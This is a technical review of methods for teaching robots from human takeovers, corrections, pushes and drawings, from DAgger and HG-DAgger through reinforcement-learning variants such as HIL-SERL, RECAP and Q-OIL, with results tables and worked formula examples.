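### Labelling without the controls

DAgger is convenient when the expert is a program, but much less so when it is a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 30-second task with 20 control steps per second needs 600 labels per attempt. The person also has to choose each action without seeing its effect.

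Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared teaching a robot by demonstration with teaching it by correcting its attempts. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. For the labels, they watched a video at half speed and used a mouse to show how the arm should have moved. The policies succeeded about 60% of the time when trained only on demonstrations and about 40% when trained partly on labels.

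Five of the students then drove the robot again and tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it, where 1 would be a perfect match. People are evidently poor at stating what they would do at a given moment, even when they have just done it.

Poor labels may not explain the whole gap in success, because the robot's own attempts also led to situations that needed complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn. In a simulation with a perfect expert, DAgger did better than training on demonstrations when the policy was too simple to represent the expert, but the two did equally well with a more flexible policy, which fits the later theory.

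When the system carries out the expert's action at only some steps, a human driver experiences the intermittent steering as a delay and may overcorrect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues suspect in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that this is why DAgger became unstable in the later rounds of their driving simulation, when the driver had less and less control.

### Human-gated takeover

Kelly and colleagues' alternative, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), gives the person full control for as long as she needs it. In their experiments, the policy drives the car until she judges it to be in danger. She then takes over by turning the steering wheel, brings the car back to safety, and presses a button to return control.

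The system records observations and actions only while the human is driving and discards the policy's own steps. After each round, it adds the new data to the original demonstrations and all earlier takeovers, then trains a new policy on the full dataset with supervised learning. The demonstrations cover normal driving, and the takeovers cover recoveries from the policy's mistakes.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Training began with 10,000 labelled steps of demonstration, followed by five rounds of about 2,000 steps each, though HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because the policy seldom needed help by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning. The researchers also tested all three methods on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over 5,000 recorded steps, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left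 the road, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to rank the methods.

The system also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy was an ensemble of neural networks, and the system logged how much the networks disagreed each time the person took over. It calculated the threshold from these values. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started in situations below it.

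HG-DAgger remains in use with much larger models. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a report by the robotics team of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes two general-purpose robot models that were trained to fold garments on 400 demonstrations. Neither succeeded in any of its 30 trials. Both improved substantially after training on another 400 episodes with human takeovers.

### Giving takeovers more weight

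According to Mandlekar and colleagues, a policy retrained without the robot's own steps may change its behaviour where it was already doing well and start making new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps these steps but gives the takeovers more weight.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is based on the idea that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, the parts of a task that need a precise series of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. If so, a takeover shows both where the difficulty is and how to get past it. IWR stores the human and robot steps separately and trains on equal numbers from each. If the person controlled 60 of 600 steps, each human step counts nine times as much as each robot step. Training on the robot's steps keeps the new policy close to the old one in the rest of the task.

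Mandlekar and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks: threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations, and each method then received about the same number of additional steps under human control. The table gives the final success rates.

| Training method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
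| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers and robot steps, unweighted | 74.7% | Not reported |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

In the threading task, keeping the robot's steps made no difference without the weighting. IWR reached 87.3% and 85.6% when trained on the data that operators had collected with HG-DAgger, so its advantage did not come from better data. However, the comparison with full demonstrations counts only the steps under human control. Operators also had to watch the robot the rest of the time, so equal step counts do not mean equal effort.

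The timing of a takeover also says something about the steps before it, because people usually take over when the robot is about to fail. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use this in a system called Sirius. It divides the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the robot steps just before a takeover, and all other robot steps. Training then maximises the average of

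w(s, a) log π(a | s)

over the data, where w is the weight of the step. A higher weight makes the policy more likely to repeat that action. Takeovers get a high weight and the steps just before them a low one.

Sirius is meant for robots already at work. A person supervises the robot while the next policy trains on the data collected so far, and the aim is to reduce the share of steps under human control over time. Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots, with two tasks in each setting. The system also worked as well or better when it stored only 15% of the data, since most routine steps are very similar.

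A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), detects failures automatically and lets several robots share human help. Over two rounds of retraining, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate because it rewinds the robot when something goes wrong, so it had more room to improve.

### Learning from the steps nobody corrected

IWR and Sirius treat most uncorrected robot steps as worth copying. But a person may let a clumsy movement pass because it does no immediate harm, and the next policy then learns to repeat it. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) presents SeRA, a method that keeps the observations from those uncorrected steps but replaces the actions. SeRA relies on later policies having learned from more corrections, so they may choose better actions in situations that the robot met earlier.

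In round 20, for example, the system runs the policies saved after attempt 5 on the observations from that attempt. The newest policy proposes a replacement for each of the robot's actions. The system accepts the proposal only if there are at least ten of these later policies and their outputs are close together. The policies plan 16 actions at a time, so if their outputs for one action differ too much, the system also rejects the rest of that plan.

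Policies can agree and still be wrong, so SeRA does not train the new policy to copy the replacement exactly. It accepts any action a that satisfies

‖a − a′‖ ≤ r ‖a′ − a₀‖

where a′ is the replacement, a₀ is the robot's original action, and r sets how much freedom the policy has. Suppose the robot moved 4 mm and the later policies suggest 10 mm. For these machine-made labels r is 1, so any movement from 4 to 16 mm is acceptable. In the simulations r is 0.1 for human corrections, so a correction from 4 to 10 mm would allow only 9.4 to 10.6 mm.

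Li and colleagues tested SeRA on five simulated tasks with a program as the teacher. In one comparison, where all methods learned from the same data, SeRA succeeded 92.0% of the time on PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. A policy that ignored the uncorrected robot steps reached 86.5%, and policies that copied those steps with the IWR and Sirius weightings reached 52.1% and 49.4%. Copying them also hurt performance on three of the other four tasks.

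These results seem to contradict those of Mandlekar and colleagues, who found the robot's own steps useful when weighted correctly. The simulated teacher may explain some of the difference, because it stepped in only when the robot's action was far enough from the best one, which left many smaller errors in the data. Li and colleagues also tested versions of IWR and Sirius rebuilt on a newer method of learning from corrections, not the original systems.

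The safeguards were essential. On a task called Square, SeRA succeeded 96.3% of the time with them, but only 31.4% without the check for agreement and 59.4% when it copied the replacements almost exactly. With no relabelling, it succeeded 93.3% of the time. Across the four tasks in this analysis, relabelling added between 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points, so most of the success still came from the human corrections.

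Li and colleagues then had a human teach a real robot to pick tomatoes. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, SeRA without relabelling in 12, and the earlier method it builds on in 8. The difference between 16 and 12 could easily be due to chance.

### Going back and trying again

In an ordinary takeover, the person starts from wherever the robot has ended up, which may be too late to show what it should have done. Rollback, a method from *Meituan-Robotics-0*, lets her return the robot to the point where it went wrong. When the robot is close to failure, she pauses it and picks an earlier moment from the recording. The robot retraces its movements to that point, and she steers it from there.

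The result is a pair of segments that start from the same state: the robot's original movements, which led towards failure, and the operator's replacement. By choosing the starting point, the operator also does some of the credit assignment. With a robot like the espresso maker, she could go back to the bad grasp. This requires the robot to be able to restore the scene. Otherwise, the operator corrects the robot from where it is, and the system records only a good segment.

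*Meituan-Robotics-0* uses the pairs in a training method called CFG-DAgger. The policy receives an extra input that marks a segment as good or bad. Demonstrations and human replacements count as good, and the segments they replaced count as bad. A single network therefore learns both what to do and what to avoid. CFG stands for classifier-free guidance, a technique also used in image generators. When the robot acts, the network predicts a good action a₊ and a bad action a₋, and the system combines them:

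a = a₋ + γ (a₊ − a₋)

With γ = 1, the robot would carry out the good action. The researchers set γ to 1.25, which pushes the movement a little further from the bad one. If the bad prediction is 6 mm and the good one 10 mm, the robot moves 11 mm. If the two predictions are the same, the formula changes nothing. This should limit the harm when a bad segment includes some reasonable movements, as long as the network has also seen them in good segments.

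Meituan's team tested the method on a task in which a two-armed robot picks up an Ethernet cable, passes it from one arm to the other and plugs it in. The training data were 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes, collected in three rounds. The team trained policies on these data with CFG-DAgger, HG-DAgger and RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence that uses a learned value function. It then tested each policy in 30 trials.

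| Method | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| CFG-DAgger | 70% | 0.90 |
| RECAP | 60% | 0.67 |
| HG-DAgger | Below CFG-DAgger (shown only in a graph) | Below CFG-DAgger (shown only in a graph) |

CFG-DAgger succeeded in 21 trials and RECAP in 18, a difference that could be chance. The progress scores are more informative. Each trial earns a third of a point for picking up the cable, a third for passing it over and a third for plugging it in. CFG-DAgger averaged 0.90 with nine failures, so all nine must have reached the last stage. RECAP's score means that at most 21 of its 30 trials got that far. CFG-DAgger therefore made picking up and passing the cable much more reliable, but plugging it in still failed nearly a third of the time. Success at this task was still rising as the team added more corrections, whereas success at garment folding and placing lettered blocks had levelled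 off.

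## Reinforcement learning from human takeovers

A policy that only imitates people's corrections cannot discover anything better than what they showed it. Reinforcement learning instead evaluates the person's movements alongside the robot's own experience and shifts the policy towards whichever actions earn the most reward. Even a clumsy correction can help, because it may bring the robot to a point from which it can find a better movement by itself.

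### How a robot can overtake its teacher

Many of these methods train a critic, a neural network that estimates the action-value function Q(s, a). Suppose a recorded step took action a in state s, earned reward r and led to state s′. Training moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′, and γ is the discount factor. This is temporal-difference learning. A success first raises the value of the last step, then of the step before it, and so on back through the attempt. The formula asks what the current policy would do next, not what happened next in the recording, so the critic can also learn from steps by a person or an older policy. It can even combine a good start from one attempt with a good finish from another.

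Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Because of the discount factor γ, faster successes have higher values. If γ is 0.98, a success 100 steps away is worth about 0.13 and one 50 steps away about 0.36. If every demonstration takes 100 steps and the robot happens to find a route that takes 50, the critic will learn to rate the shorter route higher, although nobody demonstrated it.

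### HIL-SERL

Luo and colleagues built a system called HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) on this principle. It works as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples supplies the reward.
2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The system keeps them in a demonstration buffer, a store of recorded steps.
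3. The robot practises, and the operator can take over at any timestep with a 3D mouse. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and takeover steps go into both.
4. Meanwhile, a separate process updates the critic and the policy, drawing half of each training batch from each buffer. It regularly sends the new policy to the robot.
5. The operator takes over less and less as the policy improves.

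Like Intervention Weighted Regression, HIL-SERL uses equal sampling to keep the robot's steps from outweighing the human's. But HIL-SERL uses the human steps to learn which actions have high value, rather than copying them.

Operators began with long takeovers that showed how to solve the task from various positions, and later needed to make only short corrections. The intervention rate, here the share of an episode's timesteps under human control, eventually fell to zero. It did not fall consistently with HG-DAgger, which imitates takeovers.

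The table gives results for six of the 12 tasks and the average for all of them. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation → HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s → 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s → 4.2 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s → 8.8 s |
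| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s → 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s → 3.8 s |
| Average of all 12 tasks | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s → 5.4 s |

For ten tasks, the imitation policy was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and roughly as many takeovers. For the Jenga and pan tasks, it was behaviour cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively. Without those two tasks, the imitation average rises only to 54.2%, so the different baselines don't explain the gap.

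Luo and colleagues also tested what the corrections contributed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and every time with the pan. The full system reached 100% on all three. The robot needed corrections for the dashboard but not for the pan. The Jenga result also can't be credited to corrections, because a whip moves too fast for anyone to correct it live. That policy started from 30 demonstrations and learned the rest by practice.

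In the memory-card task, the robot's paths gradually narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action greatly changed the critic's estimate, so the policy had a clear signal about how to move. HG-DAgger's paths stayed more scattered. Luo and colleagues argue that demonstrations and corrections mark out a route, and that the robot's own practice then teaches it to return to that route from nearby.

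They also warn against repeatedly using long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these make the critic overestimate values. Suppose the robot jams a plug at an angle and the operator frees it and finishes the task. The critic should rate the jam by what the robot would do next, which is probably to keep pushing. But its training data from that point includes only the operator's successful action, and neural networks tend to give similar actions similar values. The high estimate then spreads back to the steps that caused the jam. Short corrections, with the robot left to explore in between, worked better.

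### Learning from the decision to take over

HIL-SERL learns from what a person does during a takeover, but does not use the reason for the takeover. Usually the robot has just done something the person did not want. *RLIF* (2023) uses the decision to take over as the reward signal. Behaviour that leads to a takeover earns a negative reward, so the policy learns to avoid takeovers. The method needs no success classifier and depends less on good corrections, because someone who steers the robot badly can still provide a useful signal if they can tell when it is in trouble. RLPD, the reinforcement learning algorithm that underlies HIL-SERL, can train on this reward without modification.

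*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses both the timing of a takeover and the person's action. When the person overrides the agent, training gives a high value to her action and a low value to the agent's. Temporal-difference learning then spreads these values to unlabelled steps. The method needs no reward, and Peng and colleagues used it to teach an agent to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

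Learning without a task reward is convenient when success is hard to define, but it makes the policy depend on the person's judgment. Under RLIF, a slow robot that nobody interrupts earns the same reward as a fast one. Proxy Value Propagation explicitly aims to reproduce human behaviour. Unlike these two methods, HIL-SERL directly encourages the robot to become faster than its operator, because its reward for success is discounted over time.

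### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch for each task. Physical Intelligence instead developed RECAP to improve π∗0.6, a large vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Common reinforcement learning updates are difficult to apply to such models because of how they generate movements, so RECAP turns the problem back into supervised learning.

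The robot first attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and take over in some of them. Every step has a reward of −1, except that the last step has a reward of 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. A value function V learns to predict the total from each observation, so in a successful attempt its prediction is minus the number of steps remaining. (The system rescales these numbers, which does not change the idea.) The advantage of an action is then estimated over the next N steps:

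A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here n in the subscripts stands for N, and o is the observation. Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take another 400 steps. If 50 steps later it predicts another 320, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If it predicts another 380, the advantage is −30.

RECAP compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task and gives the policy an extra text input that marks the action as positive or negative. The policy trains on all the data and learns what each kind of action looks like. When the robot works alone, the input is always positive. CFG-DAgger has a similar good-or-bad input, but the operator's choice of segments determines the label.

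Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts, on the assumption that they are good. The robot's steps before a takeover are still labeled using the value function, so the mistake that led to the takeover can count as negative.

Physical Intelligence measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, which reflects speed and reliability. RECAP more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations for the task. The robot could make espresso for 13 hours straight.

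How much of this improvement came from corrections is harder to determine. In box assembly, each round of training added 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled. But when the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose 50% over two rounds with no corrections. In another test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

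These results fit Physical Intelligence's view that corrections can fix large mistakes but not subtle ones, such as moving too slowly. Corrections can also show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and the robot can then refine the details through its own attempts.

### Credit in rescued attempts

When a person rescues a robot's attempt, the attempt ends in success but still contains a mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that HIL-SERL gives such mistakes undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, looks for the segment containing the mistake and lowers its value.

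To find the faulty segment, PACT trains a model on 20 demonstrations to predict task progress, assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1 in each demonstration. In a rescued attempt, the segment starts where predicted progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when predicted progress has begun to recover or, if it doesn't recover, just before the takeover.

The size of the penalty depends on how far the critic disagrees with the person at the moment of takeover:

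D = max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0)

If the critic already prefers the human action, D is zero and the training targets stay the same. Otherwise, PACT subtracts D from the target of the last step in the segment and smaller amounts from those of earlier steps, which are less certain to have been at fault. If the critic rates the robot's action at 0.7 and the person's at 0.5, the last target falls by 0.2, the one halfway through by about 0.045, and the first by 0.01. Separately, PACT pushes the policy towards the human action and away from the robot action that the person replaced.

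On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3% and training time from 81 to 63 minutes. In a separate test on one task, the full method reached 90% success after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the penalty on faulty segments.

On the faulty segments, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return the attempt eventually earned, while PACT's underestimated it and was further off on four of the five tasks. However, that return includes the person's rescue, and the robot would have done worse alone, so a good estimate of its own prospects should be lower. PACT therefore corrects the direction of the error, but these measurements can't show whether it corrects by the right amount.

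Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, use a simpler rule. They subtract 0.05 from the reward of the step just before a takeover, 0.03 from the one before that, and 0.018 from the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so that penalties cannot pile up. The robot also starts from a fixed imitation policy and learns only a correction to add to it:

a = a_base + a_correction

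When a person takes over, the difference between the person's action and the base policy's action becomes a training target for the correction. If the base policy would move 4 mm and the person moves 10 mm, the target is +6 mm.

Penalising the mistake and imitating the human's correction both helped on an easy peg-insertion task. The full method reached 100% success in eight minutes, compared with 92% in 30 minutes without the penalties and 20% without the human examples of the correction. The penalties made a large difference even though they were small relative to the reward of 10 for success.

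### How closely to follow the person

Imitation speeds up early learning but can later limit how much the policy improves. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy close to human actions without making it copy them.

A separate network learns from successful demonstrations and from takeovers in which a person continued until the task succeeded. For each situation, it proposes a reference action and estimates that action's value. Training raises the main critic's estimate for the reference action if it is below this value, but does not penalize a higher estimate. For up to ten steps before a takeover, the critic also learns to rate the robot's action below the reference action.

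A second component, the Human Action Fence, learns which actions resemble those people have taken in similar situations. Inside the fence, the policy can choose whatever the critic rates highest, with no penalty for departing from the human action. Outside it, the method replaces the critic's estimate with

value of the reference action − (c + distance²)

where c is a small positive constant and the distance is from the reference action. An action outside the fence can therefore never look better than the reference, and the policy has an incentive to move back.

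ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials on five real-robot tasks. On the longest task, routing two cable branches, it reached 90% after about 70 minutes. A version with an imitation penalty inside the fence reached 45%, and the reference policy alone reached 65%. Each version had only one training run, but the gap supports the idea that constant imitation limits improvement. The fence can also be too tight. Removing it raised success at assembling gears from 95% to 100% and cut the time per attempt by about half.

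*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) treats corrections as hints about where to explore. In its study of eight people supervising simulated robots, the human actions were often worse than a trained policy's. The method adds a bonus to the reward of every step under human control, which encourages the robot to try similar actions.

A single critic would spread this bonus back to the steps before the takeover, and the robot might learn that getting into trouble pays. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards different targets:

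Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic. But both critics use the task critic to estimate future returns, so the bonus applies only to the takeover steps. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect and the policy returns to optimising the task reward. Q-OIL also includes a weak imitation term, so it does not rely on exploration alone.

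RLIF penalises what the robot did before a takeover, while Q-OIL rewards what the person did after it, so the two methods don't contradict each other. When four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, Q-OIL did better than the five other methods tested, including HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the allotted time. On real robots, with one supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the other methods and needed almost 30% less human effort.

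Q-OIL also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model. Using two arms, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation but had no bonus. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the other method in 3 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

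Several of these teams ran HIL-SERL for comparison, and their results differ greatly from those of its developers.

| Tested by | Success rate on each task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, who developed it | 100% on all 12 | 100% |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 85%, 73%, 67%, 55%, 10% | 58.0% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 100%, 94%, 84%, 0%, 0% | 55.6% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 16.7%, 6.7%, 1.7%, 0%, 0% | 5.0% |

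The averages do not measure the same thing because the tasks and robots were different, but the ranking of methods also changed. HIL-SERL easily beat HG-DAgger in its developers' tests, whereas in the tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues, HG-DAgger averaged 42.3% and HIL-SERL 5.0%.

Training time explains part of the spread. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for their easiest task and 45 for the others. On a hard peg-insertion task, HIL-SERL went from 30% after ten minutes to 94% by the end, so it might also have improved on the cable tasks if it had trained for the hours its developers allowed. But training time is not the whole explanation, because Liu, Liu and colleagues trained it for 143 minutes on their assembly task and got 10%.

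Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to insert a lid one edge at a time, but with HIL-SERL it sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening. Counting those attempts as successes would raise HIL-SERL's score from 84% to 100%. A robot that optimises a reward can find shortcuts that no demonstration contained, including unwanted ones.

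Random variation between training runs is probably a minor factor. Iavorskaia and colleagues trained each method three times, and success rates at any given point differed by at most four percentage points. Other possible causes include the cameras, the robot's low-level controller, the accuracy of the success classifier and the operator's habits, such as how long she keeps control. Nobody has yet varied these systematically.

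The developers' 100% result therefore shows what HIL-SERL can do when experts set it up and give it enough time, but it is a poor guide to how well a new team would do on a new task. The advantages reported for its successors also call for caution, because each team tested its own method against HIL-SERL, and the size of the advantage depends on how well that team got HIL-SERL to work. Independent tests with equal training time would be more informative than another comparison by a method's inventors.

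### Learning from the robots' own successes

Corrections are hard to scale because someone has to watch each robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to use corrections only at the start. Groups of up to 96 two-armed robots shared one policy for each of five tasks, such as folding clothes and packing a phone with its accessories. Training on demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and imitating takeovers with HG-DAgger raised it to 81.0%. But adding more robots to the HG-DAgger stage eventually stopped helping on two tasks and made the policy worse on a third, possibly because the operators couldn't supervise so many robots well.

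From then on, the robots learned from their own attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections. The method, FERT, trains the policy to imitate successful attempts and uses failures to decide which parts of those attempts to practise most. After a failure, FERT takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended. It searches all the robots' successful attempts for stretches that look similar and have the arms in similar positions, then trains on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot fails to fit a charger into the box, the policy trains more on stretches in which other robots fitted it.

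Average success rose to 97.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six human operators performing the same tasks by remote control averaged 16.7 percentage points lower. FERT has no critic and learns only by imitation, but it copies only successful attempts, so it can become more reliable than the people who trained the first policy.

FERT also beat RECAP by 11.5 points on average, but RECAP had only one round of improvement here, while FERT kept updating its policy as new attempts came in. Choosing what to practise was essential. With 16 robots on the phone-packing task, FERT succeeded 86.7% of the time. When it trained on all successful attempts equally, its success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

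Larger fleets generally did better. On the same task, 96 robots reached 98.3%, while eight robots ended up below the starting policy. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the fleet size, so the benefit may come from more data rather than from more robots as such. The operators no longer had to steer, but they still judged whether each attempt succeeded, reset the scene afterwards and watched for safety.

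## Redirecting a robot with touch, drawings and words

A person who wants to change only one thing about a robot's path, such as how close it passes to a laptop, doesn't need to take over control. A push on the arm, a line drawn on a camera image or a few spoken words may be enough. This is less work for the person, but the robot has to infer whatever the person didn't specify.

### Improving a proposed path

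In coactive learning, the robot proposes a whole path, the person makes it somewhat better, and the robot learns from the difference. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, used it to teach a two-armed robot to move groceries at a checkout. A planner generates many possible paths, and the robot ranks them by a score:

s(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

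Here x is the situation, y is a path, φ is a list of features measured along the path, and w holds the weight of each feature. The person can click on a lower-ranked path that beats the top one. She can also take hold of the arm and move a single waypoint, a point that the path passes through. For robots whose arms are hard to move by hand, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added a screen on which she drags the waypoint instead. If ȳ is the improved path, the update is

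w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

In an invented example, a robot carries a cup past a laptop. The two features are the cup's average distance from the laptop and its average height above the table, both in units of 10 cm. The weights start at (0, −1), so the robot prefers a low cup and ignores the laptop. It proposes a path with features (1, 1). A person moves the arm away from the laptop and happens to lift it a little, which changes the features to (3, 2). Adding the difference, (2, 1), to the weights gives (2, 0).

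The robot now keeps away from the laptop but no longer takes height into account, because the update treats the accidental lift as deliberate. Next it might propose a path with features (4, 5), half a metre above the table. The person lowers the path to (4, 2), and the difference of (0, −3) changes the weights to (2, −3).

| Path (distance, height) | Score at the start | After one correction | After two corrections |
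|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal (1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| First correction (3, 2) | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Second proposal (4, 5) | −5 | 8 | −7 |
| Second correction (4, 2) | −2 | 8 | 2 |

The person never has to show the best path. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues measure performance by regret, the average gap between the best path and the robot's path as the person would score them. After T corrections, the expected regret is at most a constant times

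1/(α√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T)/(αT)

where α is the share of the possible improvement that a typical correction achieves, and each ξ measures how far a correction falls short of that share. If none falls short, four times as many corrections halve the bound. People who make only a tenth of the possible improvement each time have a bound five times as high as people who make half of it, but theirs shrinks at the same rate.

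The researchers' method, coactive learning, did much better than one that treated every improved path as the best possible. The researchers scored each method's top-ranked path against an expert's ratings, with 1 as the maximum. Averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, coactive learning scored 0.89 and the other method 0.45, below the 0.57 for preferences that the researchers had written by hand. The other method accumulated contradictory examples, because a path it treated as the best possible in one round could be improved in the next.

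Five people from outside the project then trained the robot on ten tasks. On average, a task took three clicks, two arm corrections and 5.5 minutes. People mostly used clicks for easy tasks and moved the arm for hard ones. Two of the five rated the other participants' results higher than their own, so the robot may have been learning widely shared preferences more than personal ones.

### Learning from a push

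Coactive learning happens between attempts, but *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar update while the arm was moving. Robots that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring attached it to its planned path. A person can push the arm aside, but it returns when she lets go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high, she has to keep pushing it down until the task is over.

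Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. At each moment of contact, their system does the following:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. The formula is ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U, where ξ_R is the planned path, U is the force at that moment, μ sets the size of the bend, and the matrix A spreads it smoothly over the rest of the path.
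2. It takes the bent path ξ_H as an estimate of what the person wants.
3. It updates the weights by θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), where θ holds the weights, Φ the features of the whole path and α the step size.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, still with impedance control so that the person can push again.

The update has the same form as in coactive learning, but Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from a probability model in which people tend to choose pushes that improve the outcome without too much effort.

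Ten people tested the system on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. They had to make the arm hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control alone, learning significantly reduced the force they used and the time they spent pushing, and brought the path closer to the intended one. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of how well the robot understood them averaged 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. Predictability ratings hardly differed, at 4.7 and 4.9. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

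The conditions favoured learning. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the desired path in advance. In each task, the robot considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting, so it had little chance to misinterpret a push. With more features, errors like the accidental lift become more likely. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) warns that a robot that treats every aspect of a push as intentional learns things the person must undo with more pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes interpreting connected pushes together, since one push may make sense only in light of the next.

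Corrections are harder to handle when the robot lacks the relevant feature. For example, someone might push the arm because it blocks her view, when the robot has features only for height and distance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even a robot that tracks its own uncertainty only estimates which of its known objectives is right, without checking whether any of them is.

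### Steering a trained policy

Most current robot policies are neural networks, with no separate weight for height or distance that a push could adjust. Many are diffusion policies, which start from a random path and remove noise step by step until a plausible movement remains. Different random starts can lead to different movements, such as reaching for the left bowl or the right one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, steer such a policy without retraining it. The person can click on a point in the camera image, sketch a path or physically nudge the arm. For a click, a depth camera converts the pixel into a position z in space, and the system measures how far a candidate path τ, with positions s₁ to s_T, is from it:

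ξ(τ, z) = (1/T) Σ ‖sₜ − z‖

For a sketch, it compares each position on the path with the matching position on the sketch. A nudge replaces the first few positions, and the policy continues from there.

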